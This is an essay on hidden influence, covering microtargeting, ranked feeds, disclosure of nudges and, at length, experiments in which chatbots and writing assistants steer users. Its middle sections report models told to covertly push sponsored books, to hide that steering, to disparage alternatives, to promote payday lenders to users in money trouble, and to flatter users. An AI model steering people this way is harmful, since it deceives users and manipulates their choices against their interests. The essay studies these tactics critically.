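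So much data may add so little because people respond to the same message in similar ways. Microtargeting assumes that they respond differently, which other researchers have disputed, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes. If a good argument about housing works about equally well on young and old people, a campaign doesn't need to know their ages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) provides similar evidence. AI-written adverts tailored to personality did no better than human ones, but those built on general techniques, such as citing an authority, won 59 per cent of comparisons.

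The generic political messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment still moved opinion by six points, at least for a while. Targeting also has a use that these experiments don't test. Jamal and Collins (2025), in *Propaganda, the public spheres, and the new economic conditions*, point out that a message shown only to selected people can escape scrutiny from journalists and opponents. A campaign could promise tax cuts to one group and higher spending to another, and a voter who saw one promise would have no easy way to discover the other.

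### Behaviour modification or monopoly?

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that Google discovered it could use the data left over from people's searches to predict what they would do next, and that other companies copied it. In her account, advertisers pay more for reliable predictions, and the surest way to predict behaviour is to help bring it about, so companies move from watching people to what she calls behaviour modification. One of her examples is the phone game Pokémon Go, which led players to real places, including branches of McDonald's that had paid for the visits.

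The writer and activist Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes the industry's advertising about itself. Technology companies exaggerate most things, and he sees no reason to trust them when they tell customers they can control minds. He thinks targeting works mainly by finding people. A company that advertises nappies in a maternity ward will sell a lot of nappies without changing anyone's desires. He attributes Google's and Facebook's unusual power, where they have it, to monopoly. They bought or crushed their rivals, so people have few other places to search or meet their friends. A false answer at the top of Google misleads people because they look nowhere else.

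The measurements support Doctorow's view of persuasion. Of every 100,000 women who saw a beauty advert matched to their personality, about 15 bought something. The industry's own figures are also a poor guide. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) compared the results of 15 randomised experiments at Facebook with those of the statistical methods advertisers normally use, and the usual methods often gave the wrong answer. If a system shows fridge adverts to people already shopping for a fridge, many will buy one anyway, and the advert will get the credit.

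But Zuboff's claims about incentives and data collection don't depend on strong persuasion. Companies can profit from trying to steer people even if they mostly fail, and Pokémon Go players did walk to the restaurants. Susser and colleagues, who share many of her worries, find "surveillance capitalism" too broad to pick out particular abuses. Doctorow's alternative is also only partly tested, since an experiment that finds adverts have weak effects is no evidence that monopoly explains the rest.

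### Can small effects decide an election?

Zuboff's defenders can reply that a tiny effect on each person adds up when a company reaches millions, and may decide a close election. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes out of about 4.8 million. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 5,353 switches would have reversed the result.

At the beauty campaign's rate of 5.3 extra responses per 100,000 people, a political campaign would need to reach about 100 million people to change the result in Michigan, some twenty times as many as voted there. But buying make-up is a poor model for voting, so suppose instead that personalising a message changes the votes of an extra 0.5 per cent of the people who see it. A campaign that reached a million Michigan voters would then switch an extra 5,000 votes and move the margin by 10,000, which is almost enough to change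 the result.

That assumes the effect lasts until election day, that people scrolling past an advert respond like people paid to read it, and that a changed opinion becomes a changed vote. If the real effect is only a tenth as large, the margin moves by 1,000 votes. The other side can also buy targeted adverts, which may cancel out much of that. Small effects could still decide a contest as close as Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but so could other small influences, such as rain or a badly designed ballot paper.

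The argument is stronger when only one organisation can use the technique. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already done so. Bond and colleagues (2012) found in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* that the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that a repeat in 2012 also increased voting. The reminder involved no personality profiles and favoured no party. But if Facebook had shown it only to a million supporters of one candidate, that candidate would have gained about 3,900 votes, and no rival could have bought the same space.

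## How chatbots and writing assistants steer people

A search page usually puts paid results in marked slots, which a shopper can scroll past or block with software. A chatbot has no such slots unless its maker adds them. The same language model answers the question, selects the products to mention and describes them. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon might read that one is "a real find" and another is "fine, though some guests mention the lift". If a sponsor paid for that contrast, the user has no separate advert to skip. Unlike people who read the undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit, a chatbot's user knows that an AI is writing, but not whether someone has paid for the answer.

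The company that runs a chatbot can change the chatbot's recommendations by adding a few sentences to its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. An instruction to favour certain hotels could affect every conversation, and the model could adapt its pitch to what each traveller had said about her budget, children or bad back.

### The bookshop experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how effective such an instruction can be. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive their chosen book after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue,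 it got the five titles that best matched the request, and the software picked one at random to be "sponsored". Someone choosing at random from these results would therefore take a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

The search page put sponsored books at the top without labeling them as sponsored. One version of the chatbot also showed the sponsored book first but described every title neutrally. In the other three versions, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another they also instructed the model to hide what it was doing.

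| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

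Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no reliable difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot, and the effect was similar across all five models. So about 34 of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot would have chosen a different book after reading neutral descriptions, assuming the persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book.

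The researchers compared the models' descriptions of sponsored and other books to see how the steering worked. The models almost always used superlatives or emotional language for the sponsored books and rarely for the others. They also linked the sponsored books to the reader's tastes much more often, and their descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average. Plainly false claims were rare. The models also made the alternatives less appealing by adding caveats or by describing them in a flat sentence that gave no reason for interest.

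Criticising the alternatives was the tactic most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to the conversation, and undecided readers may have both prompted more caveats and been easier to persuade. The tactic would help explain why so few people noticed the steering, since a lukewarm remark about a rival book looks like candour.

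### Secrecy made the chatbot weaker

Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion cut the detection score by almost half, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent. Its lead over the neutral chatbot shrank from 34 percentage points to 14.

The concealed version seems to have had less influence because the models hid their bias by reducing it. They linked the sponsored book to the reader's tastes less often, gave the other books fuller descriptions and cut the difference in length between descriptions from 67 words to 29. In the researchers' statistical model, such differences in wording accounted for over 90 per cent of the gap between the open and concealed versions. Even so, the concealed version is probably the most worrying for a regulator, because it still influenced many people and hardly anyone could say which books it had favoured.

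The labelled version also suggests that the influence didn't depend on secrecy. The researchers told these participants that the chatbot would promote some titles, and more than half chose one anyway. The fall from 61.2 per cent in the unlabelled version to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant, though the margins of error allow for anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. The labelled version ran in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. But even a 12-point drop would leave the figure far above the neutral chatbot's 26.8 per cent.

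Some of the steering remained hidden in the labelled version, because the label marked the sponsored book but not the lukewarm remarks about the other four, which served the same sponsor. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. This may also explain why the detection score was only 35.1 per cent in a group that could see the label. The survey asked about "bias or promotional steering", and some people may not have counted an openly labelled promotion as either.

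### What the readers lost

After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive chatbots had convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

Another explanation is that most participants didn't care much. The books cost $7.40 on average, and a majority in every group preferred a dollar. Someone who is almost indifferent between five suitable novels is easy to steer and has little to regret. The sponsored books were also no worse than the others, because the software chose them at random from a catalogue of readers' favourites, and nobody paid more for them. A real sponsor might well want to promote a more expensive or worse product. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of product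 in one session, and that the results might differ for larger purchases.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, by three in the neutral chatbot group and by hardly anything in the search group. If 35 people in a hundred had kept their book, a fall of five means about one in seven of them changed their mind. The rest may have endorsed their choice or just stuck with a decision they had already made.

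The drop was just as large in the labelled group, which had known about the sponsorship from the start. Hearing researchers describe the exercise as manipulation may be what put people off.

### Spotting a biased answer

Dark patterns usually involve buttons and menus, but a chatbot can produce similar effects with words. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, define a chatbot dark pattern as manipulative or deceptive behaviour by the chatbot, intended or not, that steers users towards beliefs, decisions or actions they might not otherwise adopt. They identified 11 kinds from earlier research and 482 recorded incidents. These include recommending brands the user didn't ask about, flattering the user, agreeing with whatever the user believes, posing as a licensed professional and padding answers to prolong the conversation. The list may be too broad, since it includes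 opaque training data, which leaves users uninformed but doesn't obviously steer them.

The researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29. For each kind of dark pattern, they showed participants a manipulative and a neutral answer to the same question, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. In one pair, a user asked which colour of light would help with falling asleep, and the manipulative answer added a list of lamps with prices. Thirty-one participants spotted the problem, but only 17 spotted excessive flattery. When a chatbot congratulated a user for giving up medication, one participant found the reply "heart-warming". These rates are rough because some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports that participants recognised 83 per cent of the manipulative answers, but also an average of about 7.5 out of 11, which would be 68 per cent.

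Nine in ten participants noticed the lamps, but only 22 per cent of people who used the persuasive bookseller reported any bias. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues showed a neutral answer next to the biased one and asked about manipulation straight away. A real shopper sees one answer and has no reason to look for a problem. The lamps were also out of place, because the user had asked about colour, whereas the readers had asked for recommendations and got them.

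In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred the manipulative answer, often because they found it comforting or convenient. They were much less tolerant of advertising, with only one of the 31 who spotted the lamps preferring that answer.

### Asking for a comparison

Shoppers can ask a chatbot for something to compare its answer with. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Just Ask for a Table* by extending an experiment by Wu and colleagues. The model's system prompt contained an instruction to favour three sponsoring airlines. A simulated user then asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one with a similar schedule costing $500 to $700.

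Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral comparison table of the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1 per cent for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models. Nine of the twelve models then never recommended the sponsored flight in a hundred trials each, and the worst did so eight times.

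The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the added sentence also included an instruction to choose the cheapest flight, which was never the sponsored one. A prompt with a similar price rule but no table worked almost as well, cutting the rate at which the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight to 2.4 per cent. The rule therefore probably accounted for most of the reduction. Such a rule helps someone buying a flight, but there is no equally simple one for finding a gripping novel. Vaguer requests also worked less well. When the user asked the model to act as an independent travel adviser, the open models still recommended the sponsored flight a fifth of the time.

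Sponsorship also did not fully determine the models' recommendations. In a further test with a 1 per cent commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight to 15 per cent of users who had $500 and to 93 per cent of those who had $200,000. Raising the site's commission to 20 per cent made little difference.

The models did less to protect users' interests when the product was a loan. The researchers told them to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and had a simulated user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 out of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search that would also count a warning against a lender as a promotion, but the researchers checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors were rare. Maier and colleagues think that comparison tables would not protect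 people with money troubles, who are in no state to shop around, and that developers would have to train models to refuse to promote these lenders.

These exchanges were scripted and had no human participants, so they show that the request works when someone makes it, but not how many people would think to make it. Someone who doesn't suspect the chatbot has little reason to add the sentence.

### Adverts in ChatGPT

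In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the biased instructions or answers, and the results don't show that any company does the same. OpenAI has so far described a more conventional kind of advertising for ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, and began testing it in the United States in early 2026. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports that the adverts appeared below responses, and only for logged-in adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that adverts would be "clearly labeled as sponsored and visually separated" from the answer and would not influence it.

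Chatbot advertising has grown quickly. OpenAI announced on 31 August 2026 that adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*). According to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October the adverts were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT was reaching more than 1.2 billion people a week. Google has also put adverts in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages.

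OpenAI uses the conversation to choose which advert to show. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists signals including the context and intent of the current conversation, the advert's text, and the advertiser's hints about relevant topics. If the user has left personalisation on, the system also draws on their wider use of ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction between advertisers. OpenAI says the adverts don't affect ChatGPT's answers.

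If that account is right, ChatGPT's adverts resemble a search page more than the persuasive bookseller. The closest version in the experiment is the neutral chatbot, where 26.8 per cent of participants chose a sponsored book, but even it mixed unlabelled sponsored titles into its recommendations. The 61.2 per cent figure measures what OpenAI could do if it stopped separating adverts from answers, not what its adverts do now.

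Users largely have to trust that advertising does not influence a chatbot's answers, because they cannot tell from an advert's label whether the answer above it is independent. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to audit these systems without access to their objectives and logs. One biased recommendation would also be weak evidence of advertiser influence, since a model may favour a brand simply because the brand is common in its training data.

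Advertising formats have also moved further into the conversation. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advert talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). This format is closer to the labelled bookseller, which still persuaded many people. But a person who has just clicked on an advert has a better idea of whom the agent works for.

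In October, OpenAI introduced a visual advert format that fills the wait while ChatGPT processes a request, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrates it with grocery adverts that appear while the system generates an image. When ChatGPT adverts launched, TechInformed reported that users would not see them after generating an image. An advert during a wait is probably easier to recognise than one inside an answer, but OpenAI's early limits on placement lasted less than a year.

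### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

A writing assistant can offer the next few words without recommending anything, and the user decides whether to accept them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to test whether such suggestions can change opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and a hidden instruction made it argue for one side.

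People whose writing assistant favoured social media were twice as likely to argue in its favour as people who wrote without an assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and an assistant that criticised social media shifted opinion by 0.19 in the other direction. Few people let the assistant write the post for them. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5 per cent whole from its suggestions.

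That experiment left open whether the suggestions had worked simply because they contained good arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in a larger study of 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant that favoured the tests. Those who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect. So writing alongside the suggestions seems to influence people beyond the effect of the arguments themselves.

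Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may work out what they think by looking at their own text, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to test which was correct. About 30 per cent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too, which fits the third explanation best. But those people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may already have differed from the others.

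In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand and then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

Most participants didn't realise this was happening. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Disagreeing with an assistant helps people notice its bias only a little. In the 2023 experiment, 30 per cent of people whose assistant contradicted their views noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 10 per cent of those whose assistant agreed with them.

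These effects came from assistants that the researchers had instructed to take one side. Jakesch and colleagues used a strong bias to find out what was possible. None of these experiments tested an ordinary assistant, such as one that helps finish an email, which has no such instruction but may lean one way by accident. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may fade. Kalla's eight-week test of a covertly political chatbot found only a very small effect.

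Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but the experiments did not test whether the shift lasts or changes votes.

The researchers had expected a warning to protect people, but "nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others straight after it, but neither group's opinions shifted any less.

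Believing that an AI is biased does seem to protect people in some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people discussed a misconception with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. One possible reason for the difference is that someone arguing with a chatbot can treat it as an opponent and discount what it says, while someone using autocomplete is writing her own opinion, and the suggestion completes her sentence.

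## Why people do not notice, and whether telling them helps

Warnings did little to protect people from the biased writing assistant or the sponsored bookseller. Such a warning tells people only that something is trying to influence them, and they might need to know more than that.

### Four things that can be hidden

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a map Uber shows its drivers that mixes current and predicted demand. A driver who sees a bright patch near a stadium probably knows that the app is trying to influence her and that Uber wants more cars on the road. But she cannot tell how much of the colour represents passengers waiting now.

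Four things can be hidden: that influence is occurring, its means, its aim, and what a person would otherwise have seen. People can know any one of these without knowing the rest. X has published the weights that rank its feed, so anyone can study the means, but users still don't see the feed that different weights would have given them. A website visitor can see that "Accept all" is blue and "Manage options" is grey without knowing that the designer chose those colours to get more people to accept.

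### How influence escapes notice

Once people are used to a phone or an app, they stop noticing it and think about what they are using it for. Susser and colleagues call this the invisibility of technology. Someone reading the news on an app thinks about the stories and rarely about why one came first. But she could notice the order if she stopped to look, so habit alone doesn't make an influence covert.

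Personalisation means people can't easily check for bias by comparing feeds. Two friends will find differences, but they expect to, because they follow different accounts and click on different things. Susser and colleagues cite Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble*, which argued that individualised experiences deprive people of shared ones, and note that others have challenged it. Comparison is difficult even if feeds don't trap anyone in a bubble. The researchers who found a conservative slant in X's feed had to collect posts from hundreds of users to see it.

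It is even harder to notice what a feed leaves out, because nothing marks the gap. For *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and used a tool called FeedVis to show them how their ranked feed differed from an unfiltered one. Many had noticed that they rarely saw certain friends' posts but had other explanations. Jezebel's *Many, many Facebook users still don't know that their news feeds are filtered by an algorithm* quotes the study's finding that some people thought they were scrolling too quickly or visiting too rarely. Others thought their friends had stopped sharing with them. One participant, who had never seen a friend post anything, had "assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person".

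These users noticed an effect of the ranking but got the cause wrong. Leaving out the posts made them doubt friendships, even if nobody at Facebook intended that.

### When a system selects information about itself

Feeds and search engines also rank material about their own workings. If a search engine put every article about search bias on its tenth page of results, few people would read one, and users would have less reason to look for bias. This could also happen by accident, because an article about ranking weights probably attracts fewer clicks than a pet video, and a system that maximises engagement will rank it lower.

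There are a few documented cases of platforms promoting or blocking material about themselves. In 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had approved Project Amplify, a plan to show users favourable stories about the company in their feeds. Facebook said it was testing a clearly labelled box and had not changed its ranking. In April 2024 Facebook blocked links to the Kansas Reflector, a local news site, shortly after the site published a column criticising Facebook. It then blocked another site that had republished the column. Meta apologised and said the blocking was a security error unrelated to the criticism. Nobody has shown that it was deliberate.

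There is better evidence that platforms have made themselves harder to study. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were recording the political adverts they saw. The company said it had to protect users' privacy under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but an FTC official replied that the agreement allowed research in the public interest. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

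Restrictions like these stop outsiders from measuring a system's effects. But a company may impose them to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or the cost of supplying data, so they don't show that it had a large effect to conceal. The claim that any big platform systematically lowers the ranking of posts that criticise it is still a conjecture.

### Wants that leave no grievance

The political theorist Steven Lukes described a deeper kind of concealment in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Some political scientists had studied power by looking at who won open disputes, and their critics replied that powerful people can also keep a dispute off the agenda. Lukes added a third dimension of power, which is shaping what people want so that they never form a grievance.

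Someone whose wants have been shaped by a system might know exactly how it works and not mind. For example, a person who has used ranked feeds since she was twelve may find a chronological feed dull and never ask for one. But people who simply like a product don't complain about it either, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that anyone has shaped what users want.

Lukes therefore looked for comparisons, such as Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. To conclude that the company's power had harmed the residents, Lukes had to assume that they would rather not breathe dirty air, which is easy to accept. It is much harder to say what the users of a feed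 would want if it had never influenced their tastes.

### How many people know that feeds are selected

In a study by Eslami and colleagues, 25 of the 40 participants did not know that Facebook selected the posts in their feed. They were surprised and angry at first. But the study was small, and Social Science Space reports that it ran from April to November 2013, when ranked feeds were less familiar.

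Larger surveys, though they asked different questions, also found that many people knew little about algorithms or profiling. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of American adults who used Facebook did not understand why their feed included some posts and not others. In a Pew survey published in 2019, 74 per cent of users had not known that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits. In a Norwegian survey published by Gran, Booth and Bucher in 2021, about six in ten people reported little or no awareness of algorithms.

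These figures can't be combined into a trend, because someone may know that Facebook chooses posts without understanding how, or may have worked out that posts are missing without recognising the word "algorithm". None of the surveys tested whether people could tell which way a feed leaned, which is much harder to discover than the fact that it is ranked.

Two to six months after learning about the ranking, most participants in Eslami and colleagues' study were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused these changes.

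### Telling people about a default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, people could protect themselves from a nudge by knowing about it.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives, in which people say what treatment they would want if they were dying and too ill to speak for themselves. The researchers randomly gave participants a form with either the comfort options or the life-prolonging options already ticked. They told some participants about these defaults beforehand and others only afterwards.

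The form asked about five treatments, including feeding tubes and dialysis. Among people who didn't yet know about the defaults, 46.9 per cent of answers favoured comfort when comfort was pre-ticked, compared with 30.2 per cent when prolonging life was pre-ticked. Among those who had been told, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent. The warning seems to have cut the default's effect from about 17 percentage points to about 10. The researchers had also explained that other participants were getting the opposite default, so people had little reason to take the ticks as a recommendation.

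The researchers then asked everyone to fill in a new form with nothing ticked. Among people who had only just learned about the defaults, the two groups still differed by 11 points. Laziness can't easily explain this, because keeping an answer now took as much effort as changing it. The original default may have altered how people thought about the choice. But the decisions were hypothetical and the participants unusually well educated, so the same default might affect a patient signing a real form differently.

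In most other experiments, nudges still worked when they were disclosed. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that people followed disclosed nudges slightly more often than undisclosed ones. That advantage is doubtful because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies with a no-nudge group, and under some corrections for publication bias. Some of the disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which gave them a reason to comply unrelated to transparency. About 88 per cent of the results came from defaults, and only two experiments took place outside a laboratory or a website.

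A few experiments did find that disclosure weakened a nudge. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes one by Gråd and colleagues in which the default was to donate part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. Disclosing the default cut the share of participants who donated from 62 to 50 per cent.

Michaelsen mainly objects that many of these experiments may have barely changed what people knew. In several, only about half the participants could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. Some people also notice a nudge without being told. De Ridder and colleagues report in *Nudgeability* (2022) that many people don't, but in a study Michaelsen cites, 71 per cent of students had spotted an undisclosed default.

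In another pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without being told, and almost 60 per cent did when a message pointed it out. So only about a quarter of participants noticed the option because of the message. If noticing it made people resist it, the difference between the two groups would be only about a quarter of that effect.

Disclosure can itself influence people. Michaelsen cites an experiment in which the disclosure message had a larger effect than the default it described. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found that people followed a default more often when the explanation for it seemed voluntary than when it seemed legally required. Candour may make people trust the source, which is reasonable if the source acts in their interests but risky if it doesn't.

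Disclosures also differ in which of the four hidden things they reveal. In *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (2019), Cheung and colleagues told customers that the aim was to help them eat well, but not that someone had moved the fruit to a more prominent place. Fruit sold about as well as it had without the message. A summary of 87 tests, published on a University of Pennsylvania website, reports that explaining how a nudge works was the only kind of disclosure that clearly made the nudge more effective.

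People could not learn from any of these messages what they would have chosen without the nudge. A woman who knows that defaults sway many people still can't tell whether a particular default swayed her, or how much to correct for it. This may be why knowing about an influence does so little to remove it.

Whether that matters depends on what disclosure is for. Loewenstein and colleagues welcomed the persistence of the effect because a hospital or a government could be open about a helpful nudge without losing its benefits. But the same result is a problem if disclosure is meant to protect people from a company whose interests conflict with theirs.

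### Warning people about targeted adverts

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested whether warnings protect people. They chose people who had scored high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and showed each person 15 real political adverts from Facebook. Ten adverts matched the participant's own personality and five matched the opposite one. Five of the ten matched adverts, chosen at random, came with a pop-up warning about possible microtargeting, which participants had to close. Participants rated each advert's persuasiveness on a five-point scale.

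| Study | Participants | Mismatched advert | Matched advert | Matched advert with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

People rated matched adverts as more persuasive in all three studies, and the warning did little to reduce this. The reduction was statistically significant only in the last study, and only barely. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning's effect was practically zero.

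That conclusion is a little too strong. They counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the advantage of matching was only about 0.15 to 0.2 points, so a warning could remove most of the advantage and still count as useless. The reduction ranged from about a tenth of the advantage in the first study to over a third in the last. The paper's title is accurate in that the warnings failed to remove the benefit of targeting, but they may have reduced it.

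The wording may also have weakened the warning. The pop-up in the later studies said the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", which some people may have taken as a recommendation. Participants also knew that the researchers had their personality scores from earlier surveys, and they might have objected more to a company that had worked out their personality by tracking them. The ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind about a policy, or whether a warning would make people less likely to click on or share an advert.

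Training may help people recognise targeting. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2021) found that giving people information about their own personality made them better at spotting adverts aimed at it. But the experiment didn't measure persuasion, and someone who recognises a targeted advert may still find it convincing.

Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are a target is not enough to neutralise manipulation. People would also need to know who is influencing them, how and why. A pop-up has little room for all of this, and few people would read a longer notice.

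### Disclosure that serves the company

A company can also use disclosure for its own ends. In *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), Wang makes this argument about FICO's credit scores, which over 90 per cent of American lenders use. The public can find out what kinds of data go into a score, and people who learn that paying bills on time will raise their score try to pay on time. Wang argues that they gradually come to see the scoring rules as natural and objective, and stop asking whether the system is fair. Lenders benefit from these well-disciplined borrowers. This resembles Lukes's third dimension of power, but it operates through accurate public information.

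Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, agrees that transparency can be manipulative but rejects this explanation. If the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone described it. Klenk also points out that there is no evidence that borrowers would overturn the system if they knew less about it.

In Klenk's view, manipulation is trying to influence people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. Whether a company manipulates people when it informs them therefore depends on why it chose that way of informing them. Suppose it explains its algorithm in a video rather than a text. This is manipulation if it chose the video only to win users' favour, even if they learn something from it, but not if it chose the video because they would understand it better.

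This explains how an accurate disclosure can still be a public relations exercise. Oddly, it also means that two companies could publish identical explanations, equally useful to borrowers, and only one would be manipulating them. Outsiders rarely know a company's motives, and Klenk admits that it is unclear whose motives count when many people make a decision. He suggests looking at the alternatives the company had. If it chose a vaguer explanation of its system over a clearer one, that is some evidence that informing people was not its main aim.

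### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the ranking. If a platform offers several kinds of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily from where the ranked items appear. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling.

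Users can learn from the written description that a system is selecting items and, in general terms, how it does so. The description may include little about the platform's commercial aims, and it can't show a user which posts she missed. The switch is more useful for that, because a user who moves between two feeds can see some of what each leaves out. It works a little like FeedVis, except that users have to remember one feed while looking at the other.

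There is little public evidence on how many people read the descriptions, but putting them in terms and conditions probably means few do. Paunov and colleagues complain that transparency in practice often amounts to "convoluted legal information". The closest evidence on switching feeds comes from the American experiment on X, where most participants were already using the algorithmic feed. Some no doubt preferred it, and others may never have thought about it.

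Platforms can also make the alternative inconvenient. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make it easier for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to choose a feed not based on profiling, and to save their choice. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. When an app keeps switching an option off, low use is poor evidence that people don't want it.

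### Could anything prove the theory wrong?

Theories of hidden influence can seem impossible to refute, because a believer will accept people's reports that an algorithm steers them and explain away any denials by saying that the steering is well hidden.

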